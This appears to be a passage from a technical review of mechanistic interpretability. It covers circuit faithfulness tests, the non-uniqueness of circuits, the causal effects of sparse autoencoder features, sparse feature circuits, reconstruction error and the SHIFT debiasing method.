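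When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map failed. Held-out inputs can catch some of this overfitting, but only if they differ from the training inputs in the right way, because the 100% scores also came from held-out sentences. The other obvious defence is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. This supports the restriction but doesn't prove that it is justified, so the interpretation of a high IIA still depends on assuming that the representations are linear.

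### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even with a fixed test and no flexible maps, the explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each of these circuits.

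They also started from algorithms instead of circuits. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the variables to neurons with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. All these explanations predict the output, but most contradict each other about the intermediate steps.

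Larger networks made the problem worse. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results come from very small networks, and the circuit search required only perfect accuracy. A completeness test would reject any circuit whose complement can also do the task. But it would not determine which logic gates a given circuit's neurons implement, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling the model. It does matter for claims about how the model reaches its answer.

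### Baselines and hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how well other circuits of the same size would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compares published circuits with circuits built from random paths through the model. The IOI circuit and the circuit for completing years were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, so their scores aren't due to chance.

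Shi and colleagues also designed three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the complement's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and records how much the output changes. Repeating this many times shows how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the output, and removing any edge in the original circuit should change it more.

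| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the year circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test found no difference, and they did not measure how often the tests miss one. They also found that, under counterfactual ablation, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating either of these two circuits alone. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable score by itself.

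Beating a random baseline is fairly weak evidence for a circuit. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) outranked 100 random edge sets of the same size, so the comparison could not help choose between them. It also doesn't account for the search, since the best of thousands of candidates will probably beat a random circuit even if none of them is meaningful. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by swapping the labels within each pair of inputs and repeating the entire selection procedure, which shows how good a result the search would produce by chance. Passing this test does not establish that the selected units are minimal or unique.

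The choice of inputs is another source of error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a unit's exact causal effect varies greatly from one input to the next, and that small changes to the data or the search settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend reporting a circuit's stability alongside its faithfulness.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of an explanation. It replaces each activation with its value on another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is correct, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

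Someone who plans to use a circuit, for instance to decide which parts of a model to prune, should test that use directly. *CircuitKIT* (2026) found that the correlation between a circuit's faithfulness and the performance a model retained after pruning was positive on some tasks and negative on others, and in the clearest case it was negative.

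## Do features that score well also drive the model's behaviour?

A dictionary feature that is active on almost every plural subject and little else would score well on automated interpretability and sparse probing. But ablating it on "The parents" might barely change the logit difference between "are" and "is".

A feature's score can fail to predict the effect of intervening on it for several reasons. The model may store grammatical number in two places, for example, and the layers that choose the verb may use only the one the feature doesn't capture. Other features may carry the same information, so that removing one leaves most of the information intact. The intervention can also push the model outside its normal range. Steering, for instance, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, and a large multiple can produce an activation that no text would. The feature's behaviour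 on ordinary text is then a poor guide to what the model will do.

### What activations alone cannot determine

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics computed only from activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the second is zero on every prompt. Three formulas then fit the data equally well: output = h₁, output = h₁ + 5h₂ and output = h₁ − 5h₂. If a researcher steers by adding (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 0.6, 4.6 or −3.4, respectively. Every correlation and significance test would be the same under all three formulas, so a researcher couldn't use them to determine even the sign of the effect.

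The problem arises whenever an edit moves the activation in a direction along which the prompts don't vary. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. The figure is this high partly because they compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven, which can cover at most ten directions. A researcher with the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in any direction.

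Guo and colleagues therefore use the gradient to define an intervention's attribution:

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Here h is the activation, Δ(h) is the change that the intervention makes to it, and F is the model's output, in their case the log-probability of the right answer. This is the attribution patching formula, applied to steering or ablating a feature. They compare α with ρ, the change predicted by a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. The gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

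ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Each example below isolates one term.

| Term | Why the probe and the gradient differ | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output curves, so the slope fitted across prompts differs from the local slope | h is −1 or 1, F = h³, the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | The probe credits one coordinate with the effect of another that varies with it | h = (x, x), F is the second coordinate, the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
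| Edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together | h is 0 or 2, F = h²/4, the edit sets h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The omitted-variable example corresponds to a plural feature that later layers ignore. The covariance example shows a limit of α itself. Setting h to 0 lowers F by 1 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicts. As with attribution patching, only a real intervention can show how far off the estimate is.

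Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one residual-stream SAE, using eleven tasks that included factual recall, arithmetic and IOI. They first selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature's activity helps predict the output. For these features, the attribution was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient. In a separate test of the features with the largest probe coefficients, gradients matched the effects of very small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected. When the step equalled the feature's maximum activation, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 4–24% of the FDFI features, depending on the model. At five times that size, the share rose to 65–74%.

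Ablation is a more useful test because the feature's own activity sets the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues ablated one feature at a time on prompts they had not used for selection. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the change, and how well its predictions correlated with the actual changes.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
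|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong, which helps explain why the probe's 17–35% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. This happened for about 30% of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, even though their attribution was not negligible. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but their sign still differed from the attribution's in 16–54% of cases, and they typically overstated the attribution's size by a factor of 3 to 18. The choice of position therefore explains some of the gap between probe and attribution, but far from all of it.

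In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first out of 39 raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to perform better, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

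### Matching directions that never activate

The tests above all use real models, whose true features are unknown. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 input variables into eight numbers, and during training it learned to keep 22 of the variables and drop the other ten. Bal matched each of the 22 to the closest decoder direction in each of two SAEs with 128 features: a good one with four active features per input, and a deliberately poor one with 13.

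Bal then presented one variable at a time and ablated the matching feature. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were causally inert. The feature was never active when its variable was present, so ablating it changed nothing. In the good SAE, two of the 22 (9%) were inert.

The 77% is easy to misread because Bal describes these features in the abstract as having met the standard threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.90. The poor SAE recovered only about 11% of the variables by that standard, so most of the 17 were bad matches. When Bal retrained both SAEs with fully deterministic settings, 18 variables met the threshold in the poor SAE, and three of those (17%) were inert. Two were again inert in the good SAE.

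The two failures in the good SAE are more surprising, because both features matched their variables with a cosine similarity above 0.999. The toy model stored pairs of variables as opposite directions along one axis. An SAE feature can't have negative activity, so the one feature on that axis is active for one variable and inactive for the other. The matching procedure ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts both variables as recovered. Counting only matches with the right sign would remove these cases.

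Steering and ablation gave different results for the same features. When Bal forced one of the silent features on and reversed its direction, the output for its variable rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. This feature would be effective for controlling the variable even though it would be useless for detecting it. Researchers who call a feature "causal" should therefore specify which intervention they used.

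Absorption also leaves features inactive where their concept is present, so the problem is not confined to toy models. Bal's check on GPT-2 small is too limited to estimate a rate, because only seven of 83 concepts had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven was inert.

### The effect depends on the dictionary

If a feature is active on a single word, removing it should lower that word's logit, which gives a simple causal test in real models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran this test on seven combinations of models and SAE collections. They identified the features by how closely each decoder direction matched a word's input vector. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating random features with similar activity.

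This is good evidence that the features affect the output, but most of the effects were small. Ablating a feature for a number lowered that number's logit by 0.52 on average. For ordinary nouns the average drop was 0.06, and only 13% of noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. With Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop grew with depth, from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Features in early layers affected the layers that followed more than they affected the output.

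Results also differed between SAEs for the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs but in only nine of 26 with Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. After ablation, they read off the word's rank from the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of Llama Scope features, which suggests that other features made up for the loss, compared with 62–71% of Gemma Scope features on the two Gemma 2 models. They present this as a difference on the same base model, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama and DeepSeek models, so the difference could come from the models themselves.

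Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, varied the dictionary while keeping the model and the causal test fixed. The model, AION-1, estimates galaxy properties from images and catalogue data, including a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels typically changed the model's brightness estimate by 79%, almost always downward, even with the image unchanged. Kendiukhov trained 15 BatchTopK SAEs on the activations of one layer and picked the features whose activity best distinguished correct maps from shifted ones. Adding a vector built from these features should reverse the change in the brightness estimate.

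| Steering vector | Share of the lost brightness estimate restored |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13% |
| SAE features, 15 dictionaries | 26–75%, median 52% |
| Difference between the two average activations | 64% |
| Principal components | 68–73% |

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, but 13 did worse than the difference between two average activations. Three SAEs that differed only in their random seed restored 46%, 63% and 64%, so a study with a single seed could have reached a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion. Reconstruction error didn't help to identify the dictionaries that steered well. The SAE with the lowest error restored 54%, while the one that steered best had nearly three times as much error, and only about a tenth of its features ever became active. The test covers one behaviour of an unusual model. It uses combinations of features to steer, so it doesn't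 measure how well any single feature works.

### Supervised features on a known circuit

A poor result for an SAE could also mean that the model has no sparse, controllable features for the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) rules this out for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by building a dictionary from labels. The paper describes each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for an attribute's value is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average.

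With this dictionary, three active features are enough to approximate an activation well. A researcher changes "Mary" to another name by subtracting one vector and adding another. The results agreed with those of a true activation patch more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the repeated name, where even an unedited model often gave the expected answer.

Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs at the same places in the model, some on IOI sentences and some on general web text. For each edit, an algorithm chose which SAE features to remove and add, so the test didn't depend on labels. The IOI-trained SAEs could change the order of the names with a few features, but had only a small effect on the non-repeated name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more features, and their edits sometimes removed nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. The web-trained SAEs controlled the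 model about as well as IOI-trained SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values.

The web-trained SAEs' features were poor for controlling the circuit, even though many had accurate descriptions in terms of names and positions that fitted the known role of each attention head. The IOI-trained SAEs did better. Keeping only their interpretable features often preserved much of the model's performance, and choosing edits by label worked nearly as well as choosing them by algorithm. Makelov and colleagues used an early SAE design and didn't tune it exhaustively, so newer SAEs might do better.

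Makelov and colleagues also found two specific failures in the queries of one name mover head. In one, which they call feature occlusion, the SAEs learned many features for the non-repeated name and few for the repeated one across a wide range of training settings, even though ablating either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the non-repeated name are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. The training loss favours longer components whether or not they affect the model's output more.

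The other failure, over-splitting, affected the order of the names. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more features. Each was active on a small group of sentences that had nothing obvious in common beyond the order of the names. SAEs trained with other seeds or on other data learned similar features more often than chance would predict, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many randomly initialised features had a lower loss than an ideal one with a feature per cluster. Ablating one of ten such features removes the information from only some of the sentences, so each feature may look unimportant in a causal test even if the model depends heavily on the attribute.

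### Effects that change with the context

Averaging effects across prompts can also hide a feature that matters on every prompt. For example, if a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the text, ablating it would lower the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of "georgia" in another, so no single word's logit would change consistently.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduce Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study such cases. They ablate the same feature in many contexts and record the change in the model's logits each time. The baseline is the model running on the SAE's reconstruction, not on the original activation, so reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the feature's effect. They then examine the resulting vectors, which should all point roughly the same way if the feature works like a simple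 control.

This was rare in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, which hold information such as the country a city belongs to, from "pointer-like" features, which support operations such as copying or applying a rule given in the prompt. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few dimensions, though usually more than one, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. Some of this difference could come from how the researchers selected the features. They selected value-like features by intervention, using RAVEL, and looked for pointer-like ones among features active just before the answer.

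Scattered effects are a problem for steering, which adds the same direction in every context. They matter less for circuit analysis, which can measure a feature's effect on the right answer to each prompt. For example, a copying feature could be essential to a circuit but useless for steering.

### Choosing features by what they do

Results on steering have been mixed. According to Hoang and colleagues, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found SAE features unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler baselines. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text the model produces. Steering improves when researchers choose features by their effect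 on the output.

These results are compatible, because a search based on activity or labels can miss features that are useful for controlling the model. Kendiukhov selected features by how their activity differed between correct and shifted maps, so the same dictionaries might have done better with features chosen by their effect on the brightness estimate.

Guo and colleagues tested selecting features by their effect on the model's output. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used gradients on one set of prompts to choose up to ten features, then ablated them together on another set. In all 28 cases, this changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating features chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. The gradient-chosen features also had a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI, the most elaborate of the activity-based methods, in 23 cases. However,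 the average difference was not statistically clear, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI features had the larger average effect. Careful analysis of activity can therefore find influential features, but it can't guarantee their effects.

Gradients also became less useful for ranking features as the interventions grew. Among features that FDFI had already selected, Guo and colleagues looked for the one with the largest steering response per unit of change. At a step equal to each feature's maximum activation, the gradient ranked the most responsive feature first in 16 of 28 cases. FDFI did so in three, about as many as expected by chance. At five times that step, the gradient did so in only five. Someone who plans to steer that strongly would need to test the candidates at that strength and check whether they also affect unrelated outputs.

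## How can dictionary features serve as the nodes of a circuit?

Ablating features one at a time shows which of them affect the output, but not how they affect one another. In 2024, Marks and colleagues proposed sparse feature circuits, which treat SAE features as parts of the model. Researchers can patch these features and trace the connections between them, as they do with attention heads. Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

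### Building the graph

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, with 64 features per dimension, or 32,768 in each SAE. They then wrote each activation x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

where the vector ε is the reconstruction error. Because the equation includes ε, it is exact, and rewriting the model this way doesn't change its output. Every feature at every token position becomes a node, and every error vector becomes an error node.

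The next step is to estimate each node's indirect effect from gradients. Raising f₁ moves the activation along d₁, so the slope for that feature is the gradient at x multiplied by d₁. A program would normally compute the error term ε as x minus the reconstruction. Raising f₁ would then lower ε by the same amount and leave x unchanged, so every feature would seem to have no effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding ε constant when they compute the features' gradients. Plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged gradients over ten points. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found circuits of comparable faithfulness with relevance patching, which needs less computation.

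The researcher keeps the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold, and then estimates the edges between them:

edge effect = (slope of the output measure per unit of the later node) × (slope of the later node per unit of the earlier node) × (change in the earlier node)

For an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the middle factor, which is the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, needs a correction. The earlier feature also affects the later one through the attention and MLP nodes in between, and those paths have their own edges, so their contribution is subtracted. Suppose the later feature rises by 0.9 per unit of the earlier one, and 0.2 of that 0.9 passes through an MLP node. The direct edge then has a slope of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the patch lowers the earlier feature by 2, and the output measure rises by 0.5 per unit of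 the later feature, the edge's effect is 0.5 × 0.7 × (−2) = −0.7. A separate threshold removes weak edges.

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Marks and colleagues expected training SAEs to be the main obstacle in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the size of the dictionaries, which makes intervention-based searches too computationally demanding. It uses sparse regression to estimate how features depend on one another.

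### Four kinds of agreement

The agreement benchmark contains four sentence structures.

| Structure | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

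Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on held-out sentences, using mean ablation. Averaged over the four structures, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 coordinates to explain half of it. Completeness showed a similar gap. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of coordinates to do the same. These scores cover the circuits only from layer 2 onward, because earlier nodes mostly respond to specific words and the held-out sentences use different ones. Arora and colleagues later reran the comparison with MLP neurons.

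Error nodes also make the comparison uneven. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers that the method keeps or ablates as a whole, whereas a coordinate is a single number. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, the error node would contain the entire activation, and a handful of such nodes could form a small, very faithful circuit that explained nothing. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach.

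One reason may be that SAE reconstruction errors harm the model's predictions more in the residual stream. Replacing an attention output with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.01 to 0.05, and replacing an MLP output raised it by 0.06 to 0.15. For the residual stream, the increase was 0.24 to 0.58 per layer. At the upper end, the model typically gives the correct next token a little over half its usual probability (e^−0.58 ≈ 0.56). The residual stream also carries the output of all earlier layers, so an error there affects everything the model has computed so far, while an attention or MLP error affects only one of the outputs added to the stream.

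### A circuit small enough to read

For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit they could label by hand. The circuit has 86 nodes, including some error nodes, and two pathways. In one, features in the embeddings and MLPs detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts the same way but also uses features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases. At the end of the clause, attention moves the subject's number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb.

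This is a plausible algorithm, and nobody had to specify it in advance. The pathways may be real parts of the mechanism, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. The rest depends on nodes that the readable version leaves out. The result for fewer than 100 nodes is an average over four structures, and this structure seems to fall well below it.

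The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles the two structures in much the same way. The circuits for the other two structures overlap less with this one.

The features in these circuits were also easier to interpret than average. Machine learning researchers recruited from an online community rated them on a scale from 0 to 100:

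| Units | Features | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effects, agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effects, classifier of biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Here, the features with large causal effects were more interpretable, but the ratings come from one small model and at most 30 features per task. The raters also tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, so the scores for agreement features may be less reliable than those for the biography features.

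### What the reconstruction error contains

An error node can have a large effect and strong connections, but it has no label, so any pathway through one is only partly explained. How serious this is depends on what the error contains. If it consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary should help.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of an SAE's error a linear map could predict from the activation. A missing feature would leave a predictable error. If a dictionary lacked the direction for plural subjects, for example, the error would contain the activation's component along that direction, which a fixed matrix can compute. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The predicted errors pointed in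 a substantially different direction from the activations, so the map wasn't just correcting reconstructions that were too short.

The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the same number of active features per token, while the linear error shrank. They also trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five points less interpretable. These modest gaps fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, so larger dictionaries may never remove it completely.

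Nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back into the model separately, each reduced the damage to next-word prediction roughly in proportion to its size. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the SAE outputs of preceding components, so a circuit could replace a small part of an error node with connections from earlier features.

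Another option is to train the SAE on a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma-2-9B left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that this error had less linear structure. A circuit for a medical question might therefore rely less on its error nodes, although the remaining error would be the hardest part to explain.

An explanation made only of features thus describes a damaged version of the model, and the effect of the error nodes measures how much it leaves out. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. They suggest using this share to measure SAE quality. Unlike variance explained, this measure would count an error only as far as the error affects the behaviour being studied.

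### Removing an unwanted cue

SHIFT, the method behind SAEBench's spurious correlation score, uses a feature circuit to change a classifier. Marks and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that predicts profession from Pythia-70M's activations, using the biased set of biographies of male professors and female nurses.

The researchers built a 67-feature circuit for the classifier's predictions. For each feature, they examined the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, including one that activated on words related to women in women's biographies, and kept others, such as one for "nurse" and "RN". They then ablated the 55 irrelevant features and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

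The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender and should be near 50%. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
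| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 coordinates chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing which features to remove by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them automatically with the gender labels, and it worked better on the worst group. People relied on the features' labels to make these choices, and the classifier changed as intended, which is good evidence that the feature labels were useful. Marks and colleagues couldn't run the same procedure with coordinates because almost none of the coordinates were interpretable.

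SHIFT's result on Bias in Bios is weak evidence that the task needed a circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post, reports that ablating only the ten features at the token embeddings gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to SHIFT's original 76.0%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that detect individual words before the model has done any processing.

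A much simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased data and then training a classifier on layer 1, also worked, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% and no SAE. The result depended on the layer, however, and overall accuracy was 86.5% at the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The comparison also doesn't measure one advantage of SHIFT, which is that someone inspecting a circuit could discover that gender is the problem, whereas someone deleting words must already know it. A better test would use a cue that can't be removed by deleting a short list of words.

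### When the graph doesn't explain

Marks and colleagues also applied their method to behaviours they had not chosen in advance. They grouped passages by the model's internal activity and built thousands of circuits automatically. In one group, the next word was always "to", and the circuit had two mechanisms. One set of features responded to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and another responded to objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such circuits as an open problem.

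Udell and collaborators tried to explain single predictions in GPT-2 small with their own version of the algorithm. The 2025 write-up, *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits*, reports that they failed. They reasoned that if a graph explains a prediction, the last node before the output should make sense, and so should the nodes that feed into it. For each of five prompts, they looked at the words that the top feature promoted:

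| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Various surnames of Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

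By their count, only the parenthesis and "question" features predicted the right word. Going one step further back didn't help, as the strongest inputs to the parenthesis feature were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones were also among the strongest inputs to the "question" feature, though the two prompts have little in common.

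Five prompts are a small sample, and judging a graph by its strongest node is a strict test, because several features could jointly promote "Jordan". Udell's group also used plain gradients, which can underestimate effects, and didn't report faithfulness. Still, their complaint applies beyond these five graphs. The features often looked relevant to the text, but the edges rarely helped explain the prediction. They concluded that separate dictionaries for each part of a model can't be combined into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary.

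A circuit averaged over many prompts can also omit the feature that matters most on a particular one. One example comes from the spelling task that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption, in which a model names the first letter of a word. When a Gemma model does this for words beginning with E, two features in a layer-5 SAE have by far the largest estimated effects, averaged over 5,000 prompts. A very sparse circuit would probably keep only these two, but on about 20% of the prompts, such as one with the token "Env", a different feature has the largest effect.

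These other features aren't close variants of the main two. The top feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 to either main feature in only 6% of such cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the SAE. A researcher therefore couldn't find them by looking for similar directions. They might be backups that act when the main features don't, or the result of absorption. The evidence covers one task and relies on gradient estimates, so it doesn't show how often a two-feature circuit would give the wrong answer.

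*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this problem more generally. It calls a circuit consistent if mostly the same units matter across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. The paper reports preliminary evidence that feature circuits are neither consistent nor specific.

### Patching features of written reasoning

Language models often solve maths problems better when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used feature patching to test whether such prompts also change the model's internal computation. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B school-level word problems, either alone or after three worked examples. At the last token, they copied the values of selected features in layer 2 from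 the run with examples into the run without examples. They then decoded the result and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

In the larger model, the patch raised the answer's log-probability. With one dictionary size, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2. In the smaller model, patching did not reliably raise it and often made the answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts produce causally useful features, but only in a sufficiently large model.

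Chen and colleagues' control makes the result harder to interpret. They copied the features whose activity differed most between the two runs, but in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, but part of the gain may have little to do with which features they copied. Unlike a sparse feature circuit, the patched run has no error node, so decoding discards the reconstruction error whichever features they choose. They also trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, so unless they encoded both runs with the same SAE, the same feature number would refer to different directions in the two runs. Finally, only one kind of prompt contains examples, so the copied features might carry the format of an answer rather than any reasoning.

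Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing feature activity on text with and without reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning. This noticeably activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination, so many of them may be detecting words such as "wait" or "let" rather than reasoning.

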